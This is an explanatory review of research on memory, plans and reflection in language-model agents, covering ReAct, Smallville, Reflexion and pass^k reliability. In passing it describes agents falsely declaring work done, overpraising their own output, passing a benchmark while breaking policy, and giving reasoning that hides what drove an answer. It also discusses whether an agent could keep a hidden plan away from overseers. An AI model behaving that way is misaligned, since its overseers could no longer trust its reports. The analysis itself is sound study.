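# Do memory, task lists and planners make language-model agents more consistent?

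## How language-model agents work, and what consistency means for them

A language-model agent is a large language model that runs in a loop. The model reads a task, chooses an action such as searching the web or editing a file, receives the result and chooses again, until it marks the task finished or reaches a step limit. Companies use such agents to write software and serve customers, and a run can last several hours.

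Runs of that length expose faults that a single question to the same model does not. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) name three in *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks: losing track of an earlier decision, declaring a half-finished job done, and drifting away from the original goal. Much of the engineering response has been to keep text outside the model for it to reread, such as notes, plans, task lists, progress records and written reviews of failed attempts. This text might only help an agent keep its place in the current task. The claim that it also makes the agent as a whole hold to its goals and commitments is much larger and needs its own evidence.

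Engineers call everything around the model its harness or scaffold. *Agent Harness Design* (2026), a guide from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, uses the term to cover the loop, tools, context management and guardrails.

### The loop on a small task

A common form of the loop comes from *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), whose name combines "reasoning" and "acting". To answer questions from Wikipedia, the model could take three actions. "Search" returns the first five sentences of a page, or five similar titles if the page does not exist. "Lookup" returns the next sentence on the page that contains a given string, and "finish" submits an answer.

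Suppose a model is asked whether *Frankenstein* came out before *Dracula*. Its prompt contains some worked examples and the question. The model first writes a thought, saying that it needs two dates and will begin with *Frankenstein*. Then it writes an action, a search for that title. Ordinary software runs the search and appends the result, which gives the year 1818. The model rereads everything from the top, writes that it still needs one date, and searches for *Dracula*. The second result gives 1897. The model then writes a thought comparing the years and submits "yes" with the action "finish".

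In ReAct's notation, the context at step t is the list c_t = (o_1, a_1, …, o_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, o_t) of every observation and action so far, and the model picks its next action from a probability distribution that depends on c_t. ReAct also lets the model write thoughts. A thought doesn't affect the outside world or bring back an observation, so c_{t+1} is c_t plus the thought. The model's weights stay fixed while the agent runs, so anything that makes step 40 agree with step 3 must come from habits learned in training or from the text in the context.

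Thoughts of this kind partly serve as a plan or a progress note, but their measured benefit on the Wikipedia tasks was small. With PaLM-540B, a Google model, Yao and colleagues found that adding thoughts to actions raised exact-match accuracy on the question set HotpotQA from 25.7% to 27.4%, and accuracy on the fact-checking set Fever from 58.9% to 60.9%. They also read a sample of failed HotpotQA runs and attributed 47% of them to faulty reasoning, including runs in which the model got stuck repeating the same thoughts and actions. A later critique, *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024), attributed ReAct's performance on tasks such as the household text game AlfWorld to the close resemblance between the worked examples in the prompt and the task itself, rather than to the interleaved thoughts. Both results concern old models, but the critique's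 doubt applies to every aid discussed below, because a gain after adding text does not show which property of the text produced it.

### Why long runs outgrow the context window

The context window is the limited amount of text that a model can read at one time, including its own earlier output. It is measured in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In the *Frankenstein* example the list stays short. On long work, *Context engineering* (He, 2026) describes tool results, reasoning and user messages piling up until the run hits the limit or the operator pays for text that no longer helps. An agent that adds 2,000 tokens at each step fills a window of 200,000 tokens in a hundred steps, and one large file can take up much of that space. The engineering notes in *Building an internal agent* report that even a window of 1,047,576 tokens can run out, but that most internal company agents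 never reach that limit.

Larger context windows postpone the limit but don't remove the problem. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes "context rot", the finding that a model recalls information from its context less accurately as the number of tokens grows. Anthropic attributes this partly to the transformer, the design behind current language models. Every token in a transformer can attend to every other, so n tokens make n² pairs, and the model becomes less able to track them as n grows. Anthropic also points to training data, which contains fewer long sequences than short ones. The decline is gradual, and its size varies between models.

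Chen and colleagues separate three properties that people often confuse. A long horizon is a property of the task, meaning that it requires many steps. Long context is a property of the model, meaning that it can take in a lot of text at once. Long-term memory is a property of the system, meaning that information from one step or session remains available at a later one. An agent with a very large context window still has no long-term memory if each session starts blank.

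### Four kinds of aid

External memory is text that the harness stores outside the context window and brings back later. The simplest form is a scratchpad, where the agent writes notes during a task and sees them again on later steps. Other systems keep a larger store and load an entry only when the agent asks for it or a search returns it as relevant. Anthropic gives the example of Claude playing Pokémon over thousands of steps and keeping notes on how many levels a creature had gained towards a target, which regions it had explored and which attacks worked against which opponents. The model therefore reads its own earlier account of events, rather than the events themselves, at moments that the harness or the agent picks.

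Explicit plans and task lists put the agent's intentions into the text the model reads. Before the first action, the agent itself, a person or a separate model call known as a planner writes a plan that breaks the task into steps. A task list is a plan with a status mark for each step, which the agent updates as it works. Whoever writes the plan has to choose how much detail to fix in advance. In Anthropic's *Harness design for long-running application development* (2026), the engineer Prithvi Rajasekaran told his planner to describe only the product and its broad technical design, because a wrong detail in the plan would carry through to everything the agent built on it.

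In a reflection loop, the model writes a review of its own attempt, and the harness adds that review to the model's input on the next attempt. The model usually writes the review after a failure or at the end of a stage of work, and includes a diagnosis and advice. The review's value depends on where the diagnosis comes from. Rajasekaran reports that agents tend to praise their own output confidently even when a human observer finds it plainly mediocre. Chen and colleagues highlight the finding that self-correction does not reliably improve reasoning without an outside check. A failed software test is one such check.

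Progress files carry a task from one session to the next. They are useful because each new session "begins with no memory of what came before", as Anthropic put it in a statement quoted by the news site VentureBeat. Unlike a task list, which may be used only within one run, a progress file has to make sense to an agent that has seen nothing else. The conference organisation AI Engineer (2026) describes a working arrangement in which the first agent turns a request into a list of features with a pass mark for each, a progress file and a version history of the code. Every later session starts by establishing the working directory and reading the progress file. The developers stored the feature list in JSON, a structured data format, because their models overwrote it less often than ordinary text, though the format does not prevent destructive edits.

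### Compaction and context reset

When the context window fills, the harness has two main ways to continue. One is compaction, which replaces the earlier part of the history with a summary and continues the same run. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has the model summarize the message history, keeping design decisions and unresolved bugs and dropping redundant tool output. It then continues with the summary and the five files it used most recently. This can lose a detail that seemed unimportant when the model wrote the summary but matters fifty steps later.

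A context reset clears the window and starts a fresh agent with a written hand-off. This removes the clutter, but the new agent has only the information in the hand-off. In one documented case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up work early as it approached what it treated as its context limit. Anthropic calls this "context anxiety". Compaction alone did not stop it, because the run continued without a clean start, so the engineers had to use resets. The next model they tried, Claude Opus 4.5, largely lacked this tendency, and Rajasekaran dropped the resets.

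### Four things that go by the name of consistency

A task from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) helps distinguish the meanings of consistency. The benchmark simulates shop and airline service desks, where a language model plays the customer and the agent must follow a written policy. In this task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop allows only one return or exchange per delivered order. If she must choose, she wants the option that saves more money, and she wants to know both amounts.

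Keeping to the goal means that the agent keeps serving her request within the shop's policy throughout the conversation. Researchers call movement away from the original goal during a run "goal drift", and some have measured it in a simulated trading firm. Not contradicting oneself means that the agent doesn't tell her the order qualifies for a return and then deny it when nothing has changed. An agent that quotes both savings but closes the conversation without filing the return has abandoned the task, regardless of what it said earlier. The remaining meaning, run-to-run reliability, is that the same request leads to the same correct outcome each time, so checking it takes more than one conversation.

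An agent can be perfectly repeatable and still fail every customer. For example, it might misread the policy the same way in every run, never contradict itself and always finish.

Yao, Shinn and colleagues proposed measuring run-to-run reliability with pass^k, the chance that all k independent runs of a task succeed, averaged over tasks. The older pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. It suits code generation, where a test suite can pick out the attempt that worked, but an agent serving a customer gets only one attempt. If an agent succeeds in 90% of runs and the runs are independent, pass^8 is 0.9^8, or about 43%, while pass@8 is nearly 100%.

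To estimate pass^k, researchers run a task n times, count the successes, and divide the number of ways to choose k of the successful runs by the number of ways to choose k of all n runs. With eight successes in ten runs and k = 3, the estimate is 56/120, or 47%. *CAST* (2026), a paper on training agents to use tools, still applies the measure to *τ-bench*. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) recommends the benchmark for such work because its long dialogues let errors accumulate.

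An average success rate cannot simply be raised to the eighth power to get pass^8, the chance that an agent succeeds in all eight runs of a task. In the original results, GPT-4o, then among OpenAI's best models, succeeded on about 61% of shop tasks in single runs, and its pass^8 was about 25%. With the same 61% chance on every task, pass^8 would have been about 2%. If the runs of each task are independent, the much higher figure means that the agent managed some tasks almost every time and others hardly ever. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) tested the assumption that runs are independent and have equal odds of success, and found systematic violations. They also report that reliability generally falls as tasks get longer.

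The *τ-bench* score is also limited because it checks only the final state of the shop's database and whether the agent's replies contain the required information. Yao and colleagues concede that an agent could pass even if it broke the policy by filing a return without asking the customer to confirm. An agent could therefore get a perfect pass^8 while breaking the policy in all eight runs.

### Task tracking, coherence and three tests

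That gap between outcome and conduct requires a distinction between local task tracking and agent-level coherence. Local task tracking means knowing which steps of the present task are done and which are left. Agent-level coherence means holding to the same goals, beliefs and commitments under pressure, across tasks and across sessions. Chen and colleagues use "coherence" more narrowly, for actions that stay consistent with a single evolving representation of the goal and the plan, which mostly concerns what happens inside one task. The customer-service agent could track its task well, correctly ticking off "return the bottle" and "quote both savings", while ignoring its duty to ask for confirmation.

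No source cited here offers a ready measure of agent-level coherence. The three tests that follow are this reference's own yardstick.

One part of consistency is whether an agent's behaviour holds when the context pushes against it. If a customer insists for twenty messages that a colleague promised her an exception, an agent with the policy in its notes can still give way, because the note adds only a few lines to a context that by then contains pages of argument against it. A test without such pressure cannot show whether an agent would keep to its goal under it.

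One test of consistency is whether an agent notices and corrects false entries in its own record. For example, its progress file might record a refund that the database does not show. An aid that restores the text accurately also restores the error, and a fresh agent after a reset has no other history to compare it with. To pass, the agent has to check the file against the database and correct it, because relying on the file alone would mislead it.

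Do agents keep their commitments in later sessions and in matters that no task list covers? A customer may have asked not to be phoned during a conversation about something else, and the task list for her next order will not include that request. Keeping such commitments matters more as agents begin to run without a natural end point. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) concerns agents that run indefinitely and decide when to act across many sessions. Most of the situations in which such an agent's commitment applies will arise after the task that led to it.

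An aid may pass one of these tests and fail another, and one that fails can still be useful. For example, a shop may need only good task tracking to handle a ten-minute return.

### What a fair comparison needs

To credit an aid with an improvement, an experimenter has to run the same model with and without it. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal and colleagues ran ten models in a plain ReAct loop and again with memory added, three times per task, using a new copy of the working files for each run so that leftovers from one attempt could not affect the next. When a harness has several parts, each needs its own test. Rajasekaran first cut his harness back all at once, and when performance dropped he could not tell which parts had mattered, so he then removed one at a time.

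A few successful runs are weak evidence that an agent is consistent. An agent with an 80% success rate on a task will pass three runs in a row about half the time. Estimating pass^8 directly takes at least eight runs per task.

Comparisons of agents with and without an aid need equal computing budgets, or gains from extra computation may be credited to the aid. In the ReAct experiments, step-by-step reasoning without actions scored 29.4% on HotpotQA, and taking the majority of 21 sampled answers per question raised the score to 33.4%. That four-point gain came from extra computation, and it exceeds the 1.7 points gained by adding thoughts to actions. Reflection loops are especially prone to this confusion because a second attempt helps even without a written lesson, so the right control is an agent that simply tries again. Anthropic compared its full harness with a single agent on a request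 to build a retro game maker, but the harness run cost over 20 times as much. The harness's game was playable and the single agent's was not, which may well justify the price for a buyer, but the comparison does not isolate the contribution of the planner or the task structure.

Results also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes harnesses as containing assumptions about what a model cannot do alone, which can prove wrong for later models. Its example is the resets added for Sonnet 4.5. Any finding about an aid should therefore name the model tested, and a finding from 2023 should be tested again before anyone applies it to a 2026 agent.

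## Generative Agents: simulated townspeople with memory, reflection and plans

Park, Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Agents*, put 25 characters into a simulated town, Smallville, and ran it for two game days. The characters had no task to finish, so consistency for them mostly means remaining recognisably the same person. Each started as a paragraph of text giving an occupation, some traits and some relationships. A single model, gpt-3.5-turbo, which then powered ChatGPT, produced everything the characters did and said. The harness combined external memory, reflection and plans, and the researchers removed these one after another to see what each contributed. The researchers describe the characters as planning and remembering only as shorthand, and do not claim that the characters have genuine agency.

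### The memory stream and its retrieval score

The memory stream is a list of records in plain English. Each record includes when it was created and when the harness last retrieved it. The simplest records are observations of what the character does or sees, such as "The refrigerator is empty".

An agent's list of memories soon grows too long for a prompt, and summarizing all of it gave bland results. When Isabella Rodriguez, who works at the town's café, was asked what she was passionate about, she answered from a summary by talking about collaborations and a clean, well-organized café. When the harness instead selected the records relevant to the question, she mentioned making people feel welcome and planning events such as a Valentine's Day party.

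To pick them, the harness scores every record:

score = α₁ · recency + α₂ · importance + α₃ · relevance

Park and colleagues give recency, importance and relevance a weight of 1 each. Recency is 0.995^h, where h is the number of game hours since the harness last retrieved the record. Importance is a whole number from 1 to 10 that the model assigns to each new record. For example, it gave 2 to cleaning a room and 8 to asking a crush out on a date. Relevance is the cosine of the angle between two embedding vectors, one for the record and one for the current situation. The model produces these vectors, which are lists of numbers that lie close together when two texts have similar meanings. The harness rescales each of the three scores so that the lowest value in the stream becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, adds the three, and fills the prompt with the top-ranked records that fit.

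Lecture slides from a Stanford course illustrate retrieval with the example of asking Isabella what she is excited about. Suppose her memory stream held only three records, with the invented raw values below.

| Record | Hours since last retrieval | Importance | Similarity to the question | Rescaled values (recency + importance + relevance) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering decorations for the party | 2 | 5 | 0.80 | 0.90 + 0.57 + 0.80 | 2.27 |
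| I enjoy organizing events and making people feel welcome | 20 | 8 | 0.85 | 0 + 1 + 1 | 2.00 |
| The refrigerator is empty | 0 | 1 | 0.60 | 1 + 0 + 0 | 1.00 |

The decorations record has a raw recency of 0.995² = 0.990. The oldest record has 0.995²⁰ = 0.905 and the newest has 1, so the decorations' rescaled value is (0.990 − 0.905)/(1 − 0.905), or about 0.90. If the prompt has room for only two records, the refrigerator record is left out even though it is the most recent.

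The formula gives higher scores to records that resemble the present situation, and it has no term for promises. A promise that Isabella made in a conversation about something else would score low on relevance when she needed to keep it. Assistants that remember their users face the same problem. Recency is measured from a record's last retrieval, so a record that is retrieved once is more likely to be retrieved again.

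### Reflections and plans

Agents with only observations to go on made shallow choices. Asked which acquaintance he would most like to spend an hour with, a student named Klaus Mueller chose Wolfgang, a dormitory neighbour whom he met often but only in passing. The harness therefore also has the model reflect whenever the importance scores of recent events add up to more than 150, which happened two or three times per game day. The model reads the latest 100 records and proposes three questions that they could answer, such as what Klaus is passionate about. The harness retrieves records for each question, and the model writes insights from them, citing the records that support each one. The insights join the stream as records, so later reflections can build on them. With reflections available, Klaus chose Maria, who shares his interest in research. Reflection here generalizes about a character's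 life, whereas other agents use it to improve at a task.

Plans keep a character's actions consistent over the day. If the model chose each action from Klaus's background and the time of day alone, he would eat lunch at noon, again at 12:30 and again at 1 p.m., because each lunch is plausible in itself. So the model drafts a schedule of five to eight items for each day, using the character's description and a summary of the day before. It splits the items into hour-long blocks, then splits the blocks in the near future into steps of 5 to 15 minutes. Each entry has a place, a start time and a duration, and goes into the memory stream.

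At every time step, the model also reads the character's new observations and decides whether the character should continue with the plan or react. When John Lin sees his son Eddy walking in the garden, the harness retrieves what John knows about Eddy, and the model suggests that John ask about Eddy's music project. The harness then regenerates John's schedule from that moment.

Many prompts include a short description of the character. The name, age and traits in it come from the starting text, but the harness periodically rewrites the rest. To do this, it searches the memory stream for records about the character's core characteristics, occupation and sense of progress in life, and has the model summarize them. New records in the stream can therefore change the character's self-description.

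### What the judges ranked

Park and colleagues tested believability by interviewing the characters with 25 questions, five each on self-knowledge, memory, plans, reactions to unexpected events, and reflection. For example, they asked who was running for mayor and what the character would do if breakfast was burning. The judges were 100 adults in the United States, recruited through Prolific, an online platform for study participants. Each judge watched a replay of one character's life and could read its whole memory stream. The judge then saw one question from each category and ranked five answers to each from most to least believable. Four answers came from versions of the harness. A crowdworker who had watched the same replay wrote the fifth in the character's voice.

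TrueSkill, a rating system related to the Elo ratings of chess players, converted the rankings into scores.

| Condition | Rating | Uncertainty of the rating (σ) |
|---|---|---|
| Full harness | 29.89 | 0.72 |
| No reflections | 26.88 | 0.69 |
| No reflections or plans | 25.64 | 0.68 |
| Human crowdworkers | 22.95 | 0.69 |
| No observations, reflections or plans | 21.21 | 0.70 |

Every difference between two conditions was statistically significant, except the one between the crowdworkers and the version with no memory at all. Subtracting the scores of successive versions gives gains of 4.43 points for observations, 1.24 for plans and 3.01 for reflections. These gains depend on the order in which the researchers removed the components, since they never tested reflections without plans. The human baseline is also modest. Each of the 25 crowdworkers wrote for one character, the researchers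 had four sets of answers redone, and they don't present the result as the best that people could do.

Park and colleagues report that the full harness was rated eight standard deviations above the version without memory. Here the standard deviation measures the uncertainty of a rating, which shrinks as more judges vote, so the figure reflects how certain the ranking is more than how much better the answers were.

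A more serious limit is that every version answered from the memories of a run with the full harness, and the researchers cut off access to some records only for the interview. They did this because separate runs would have diverged and become hard to compare. They consider the result conservative, since a character without plans would have lived through a different two days. But the experiment measures only what the records contribute to an answer, not whether the plans kept the characters' behavior consistent during those two days.

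### Where the characters went wrong

Some errors occurred because characters failed to retrieve relevant memories. Rajiv Patel, a painter, answered that he hadn't followed the election closely, although he had heard about Sam Moore's candidacy. Tom Moreno remembered that he meant to discuss the election with Isabella at her party, but wasn't sure that there was a party. Other errors were embellishments. Isabella correctly described Sam as a candidate but added that he would make an announcement the next day, which the two had never discussed. Yuriko described her neighbour Adam Smith as the author of *Wealth of Nations*. Outright invention was rarer, with six false answers out of 453 about whether one character knew another.

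The characters' behaviour also had faults. As they learned of more places, some began having lunch at the bar. A few entered shops after closing time, or walked into an occupied one-person bathroom, assuming it held several people as dormitory bathrooms usually do.

Isabella's agreeableness is more directly relevant to goals. Other characters suggested a Shakespeare reading and a professional networking event for her party. She rarely said no, although the ideas didn't suit her character, and she later said she was very interested in literature. Park and colleagues suspect the cause was instruction tuning, which trains models to follow requests. The harness may have added to the effect, because it stored the suggestions in her memory stream and rebuilt her self-description from that stream.

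The party also shows how often intentions turned into actions. Twelve characters besides Isabella heard about it, and five came. Of the seven who stayed away, three cited conflicts, and four expressed interest when interviewed but had not planned to come.

Believability ratings are a poor way to detect such lapses, because people also forget elections and take up their friends' hobbies, so an answer that reveals a dropped commitment can still seem human. The ratings support the claim that memory, reflections and plans helped a 2023 model answer in character after two game days, but they are weak evidence that the characters had stable goals.

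### Whether characters stay the same over longer runs

Those two days cost thousands of dollars in model calls, and Park and colleagues called for longer studies. Later research has repeatedly found drift. According to *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), Li and colleagues found in 2024 that models moved significantly away from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation. They proposed that the opening instruction has less influence as the text after it grows. *Stable Personas* (2026) describes a tendency to slide towards an "average persona" and argues that researchers must establish stability before they trust any social pattern in a simulation. *Benchmarking Psychological Dynamics in Generative Agents* (2026) reviews the same tendency and calls existing remedies, such as prompt changes and multi-turn reinforcement learning, localized patches.

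Drift varies with the method. *Point of Order* (2025) compared how recognisable each speaker was in early and late turns of simulated civic meetings. The average change was 0.128 with prompts alone and 0.080 with fine-tuning, which means further training of the model on relevant examples. Fine-tuning reduced the change in 12 of 18 comparisons, and the fine-tuned speakers often became more recognisable as the meeting went on.

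These studies also measure stability more directly than an interview at the end of a run does. For example, *SPASM* (2026) asks a separate copy of the model the same questions about the persona before every turn and tracks how far the answers move from the first ones.

Much of this evidence comes from conversations between prompted characters without a memory stream, so it doesn't directly retest Smallville. *MicroVerse* (Ng, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) comes closer. Its 25 characters run on Claude Haiku 4.5, compete for water, and store memories with importance scores. Each has a fixed original profile and an editable copy. Both appear in every decision prompt, and only reflection can change the copy. In runs of 40 time steps, five characters rewrote their profiles at a reflection threshold of 40, two at 80, and one at 150. Reflection helped Smallville's characters sound like themselves,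 but here it also let characters change. The evidence is thin, with one run per threshold and 8 to 15 characters dead by the end of each. Ng and colleagues add that a changed profile doesn't show changed behaviour. In a longer run, one character revised its identity five times without completing a single trade.

### Are stored sentences beliefs and desires?

A character can hold to its goals only if it has some. The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *AI Wellbeing* that agents of Park's design do have goals, on most of the leading theories of belief and desire. Dispositionalists, for example, hold that to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it were true. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini identify a Smallville agent's belief with having the matching sentence in its memory stream, and its desire with a sentence that states what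 the character wants. Isabella's starting text included the goal of holding a party, which led her to invite guests, ask for help and spend an afternoon decorating.

Interpretationists such as Daniel Dennett credit a system with beliefs and desires if treating it as rational predicts its behaviour well. Isabella's party, for example, connects many conversations that would otherwise have little in common. Representationalists require inner states that have meaning and cause behaviour, and the English sentences that the harness feeds to the model meet both conditions. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that theories tying belief to conscious experience, or to the details of human psychology, may lead to a different conclusion.

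Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude in a companion paper, *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, that people can learn what such an agent wants by reading its files and can stop a dangerous plan before the agent carries it out.

But the model produces the behaviour, and it may not follow the files. A sentence that the harness fails to retrieve has no effect, as with Rajiv and the election. Even when the harness retrieves a sentence, the rest of the prompt or habits the model learned in training can outweigh it. If different characters all drift towards one average persona, the most likely cause is the model they share, whatever their files contain. A plan can also give the wrong reasons for an action. Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 sometimes produced reasoning that justified an answer suggested in the prompt without mentioning the suggestion.

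Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini answer that the model doesn't know its outputs drive an agent, so it has no reason to mislead. They add that its weights stay fixed during a run, so it would have to store any hidden long-term plan in the memory files, where people could read it. They don't expect language agents to receive the leading prompts behind Turpin's result, and they could not reproduce the effect with GPT-4.

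This is a good answer to the worry about a secret scheme, but it is weaker against a habit such as agreeableness, which needs no plan or storage because it is present in the weights at every call. Leading prompts also occur in Smallville, since every suggestion from Isabella's friends was one. The claim that the model doesn't know its role fits prompts that ask what a character would do, but it fits ReAct-style agents less well, because there the model itself chooses from a list of actions.

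Still, people forget things and give in to their friends without ceasing to have beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* helps here by separating the question of a model's internal representations from that of its dispositions to act. The memory stream contains representations we can read, and they have some influence on behaviour. When a user, speaking as John Lin's "inner voice", told him to run for office, he did so and told his family. Experiments are needed to show how far a sentence in the memory stream governs behaviour against competing influences.

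Smallville is the most direct of the three tests of whether agents keep commitments later and outside a task list, and the result was mixed, since only five of the twelve invited guests came. The only evidence on pressure is an anecdote about Isabella, who gave way to friendly suggestions. Park and colleagues did not test whether a character would notice a false entry in its own memory stream. They identify an open risk that a carefully worded conversation could convince a character of an event that never happened.

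## Reflexion and learning from written lessons

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) applied reflection to tasks that an agent can fail, rather than to a character's life as in Smallville. The agent writes a note after each failed attempt and reads it before the next, so any improvement beyond luck has to come from the notes.

### How the loop works

Reflexion has three parts. The actor is an ordinary agent, such as a ReAct agent, that attempts the task. The evaluator scores the attempt and can be a model, a fixed rule or a comparison with a known answer. The self-reflection model writes the notes. Trial t goes as follows:

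1. The actor attempts the task and leaves a trajectory τ_t, the full record of its actions and their results.
2. The evaluator M_e computes a score r_t = M_e(τ_t), which is often just "success" or "failure".
3. After a failure, the self-reflection model reads the trajectory, the score and the notes already in memory. It writes a new note, which the harness adds to the memory.
4. The harness resets the environment, and the actor starts trial t + 1 with the notes in its context.

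The loop ends when the evaluator accepts an attempt or the trials run out. The memory keeps only the last one to three notes so they fit in the context window.

In one task from the household game AlfWorld, the agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. On the first trial it picked up the mug from desk 1, where the lamp also stood, and then went looking for a lamp. At desk 2 it tried twice to use a lamp that wasn't there, and it failed the task. The model then wrote that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, and that the lamp was on desk 1. On the second trial the agent went straight to desk 1, took the mug and switched on the lamp.

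The advice about order made no difference, since the agent picked up the mug first on the successful trial too. The useful part was the lamp's location, because the harness had put the agent back in the same room. A note like this is a saved fact about one task and would help little in another house.

### The results of 2023

Shinn and colleagues ran 134 AlfWorld tasks with OpenAI's GPT-3. The game signals when a task is complete but not when the agent has failed, so they added a rule for detecting failure. The agent had to stop and write a reflection if it repeated an action with the same result for more than three cycles, or if it took more than 30 actions. Over 12 trials, the agent with reflections completed 130 of the 134 tasks. A ReAct agent that restarted the tasks in the same way but wrote no reflections stopped improving after six or seven trials and ended 22 percentage points lower.

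That is a fair control for the benefit of trying again. But the count of 130 includes every task the agent solved on any trial, similar to pass@k, so it doesn't show that the agent would solve the same task a second time.

On 100 questions from HotpotQA, reflections raised accuracy by 20 points. In a version of the test where Shinn and colleagues gave the agent the relevant passages in advance, rereading the last failed attempt with a reflection raised accuracy by 8 points more than rereading the attempt alone.

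On programming tasks, the model got feedback by writing and running its own tests, up to six per problem. GPT-4's score on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, rose from 80% to 91%, but its score on MBPP, a similar set, fell from 80% to 77%. The model's tests were too lenient on MBPP, where 16.3% of the solutions that passed them were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the researchers stopped after four trials because the agent showed no sign of improving and its reflections weren't helpful.

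The most informative result comes from a small test on 50 hard Rust programming problems. GPT-4 alone solved 60%. With tests but no written reflections it still solved 60%, and with both it solved 68%. With reflections but no tests it solved only 52%. Shinn and colleagues explain that without tests the agent could not tell whether its program was already correct, so it kept editing programs that worked. Each eight-point difference is only four problems, so this result is weak evidence on its own.

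### When the model isn't told whether it was right

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested the same point on a larger scale. They objected that in earlier experiments, including the HotpotQA test of Reflexion, the harness compared each of the agent's answers with the reference answer and let the agent retry only if the answer was wrong. A system in real use has no reference answer.

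In their procedure, the model answers, reviews its answer, and answers again with the review in its context, for up to two rounds. In one version the harness stopped the loop as soon as the model's answer matched the reference answer, while in the other the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer. The table gives accuracy in percent on grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge (CommonSenseQA) and HotpotQA.

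| Model and question set | First answer | Reviewed, harness knows the answer | Reviewed twice, nobody knows the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

A little arithmetic explains the gap. If f is the share of all answers that a review turns from wrong to right, and b is the share that it turns from right to wrong, then

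accuracy after review = accuracy before + f − b.

When the harness stops the loop at every correct answer, b is always zero, so the score cannot fall. The score can also rise without any insight from the model. GPT-3.5 first got 24.2% of the CommonSenseQA questions wrong, and each question has five options. A program that crossed out each rejected option and guessed at random among the rest would fix half of those errors in two rounds (1/4 + 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/2). That would raise the score to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% that GPT-3.5 reached by reviewing its answers.

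b matters when the model doesn't have the reference answer. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three quarters of the time, and when it changed an answer, it more often replaced a right one with a wrong one than corrected a wrong one. On CommonSenseQA, the wrong options are often loosely related to the question, and Huang and colleagues suggest that asking the model to look for problems pushes it towards one of them. They tried three wordings of the request on GPT-4-Turbo and Meta's Llama-2, and accuracy fell below that of the first answer with all of them.

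Huang and colleagues found two other faults in such experiments. One is unequal computing budgets. When several copies of a model debated their answers on GSM8K, using nine responses per question, they scored 83.0%, while a majority vote over nine independent responses scored 88.2%. The other is a vague first prompt. In an earlier test of self-correction, models had to write a text using every word on a list, but only the review step clearly asked for all of them, so the improvement was credited to self-correction. When Huang and colleagues put the requirement in the first prompt, the model covered 81.8% of the words, and a review lowered that to 75.1%.

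The paper's title is broader than its claim. Huang and colleagues accept that models can judge some things about their own output, such as whether a reply is inappropriate, and that feedback from running code, search engines or calculators helps. So they disagree with Shinn's team less than it seems, since reflection also did harm in the Rust test when the agent had nothing to check its work against. An outside signal lets the agent stop before it changes correct work, and an error message can also show where the fault lies. The signal may come from a software test, a game's rules or a separate evaluator agent, but it is missing in many situations where consistency matters most. A customer-service agent that files a return without asking for confirmation usually gets no error message, so nothing prompts it to reflect.

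The models in these tests all date from 2023, before developers began training models to reason at length before answering, so the percentages are not a reliable guide to current ones. The dispute over self-correction has also continued. *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) has a title that contradicts Huang's, while *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) examines the "self-correction blind spot" named in its title.

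### Lessons kept for other tasks

Reflexion's notes originally served the next attempt at the same task. Many newer harnesses save lessons for different tasks, although it is unclear in advance whether a lesson will still apply. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) compared ways of doing this in *More Memory, Worse Agents*. They tested three open-weight models (Llama-4-Scout, Qwen3-Coder-Next and Gemma-4-31B) on AlfWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld, a text game of elementary science experiments. Each agent went through ten rounds of 50 practice tasks. After each round, the researchers froze its memory and tested it on tasks it had not practised. They ran the experiment with three random seeds.

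Wang and colleagues tested four memory designs that differ in what the harness keeps. Trajectory memory keeps the records of past runs and their outcomes. Abstraction memory keeps the rules, summaries and strategies that the model infers from those records. Joint memory keeps both. Anti-persistence, the design they propose, keeps the records and has the model write new advice for each task, which the harness then discards. They also ran ReAct, Reflexion, and two earlier methods that store lessons across tasks, ExpeL and AutoRefine. The table shows the percentage of test tasks solved after the tenth round.

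| Method | AlfWorld, Llama | AlfWorld, Qwen | AlfWorld, Gemma | Average of all nine settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, no memory | 29.3 | 70.4 | 72.7 | 40.6 |
| Reflexion | 46.7 | 87.3 | 98.0 | 52.9 |
| ExpeL | 7.2 | 88.0 | 96.7 | 45.0 |
| AutoRefine | 36.3 | 83.7 | 88.0 | 46.7 |
| Trajectory memory | 41.6 | 84.4 | 96.0 | 53.5 |
| Abstraction memory | 42.7 | 84.7 | 92.7 | 49.0 |
| Joint memory | 33.3 | 81.9 | 95.3 | 49.3 |
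| Anti-persistence | 54.7 | 96.0 | 97.3 | 59.9 |

Reflexion beat plain ReAct in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, though the margin was only 0.3 points on ScienceWorld with Gemma. These results support the 2023 finding with newer models and on unfamiliar tasks. Reflexion also helped on WebShop, where it had not helped in the original experiment.

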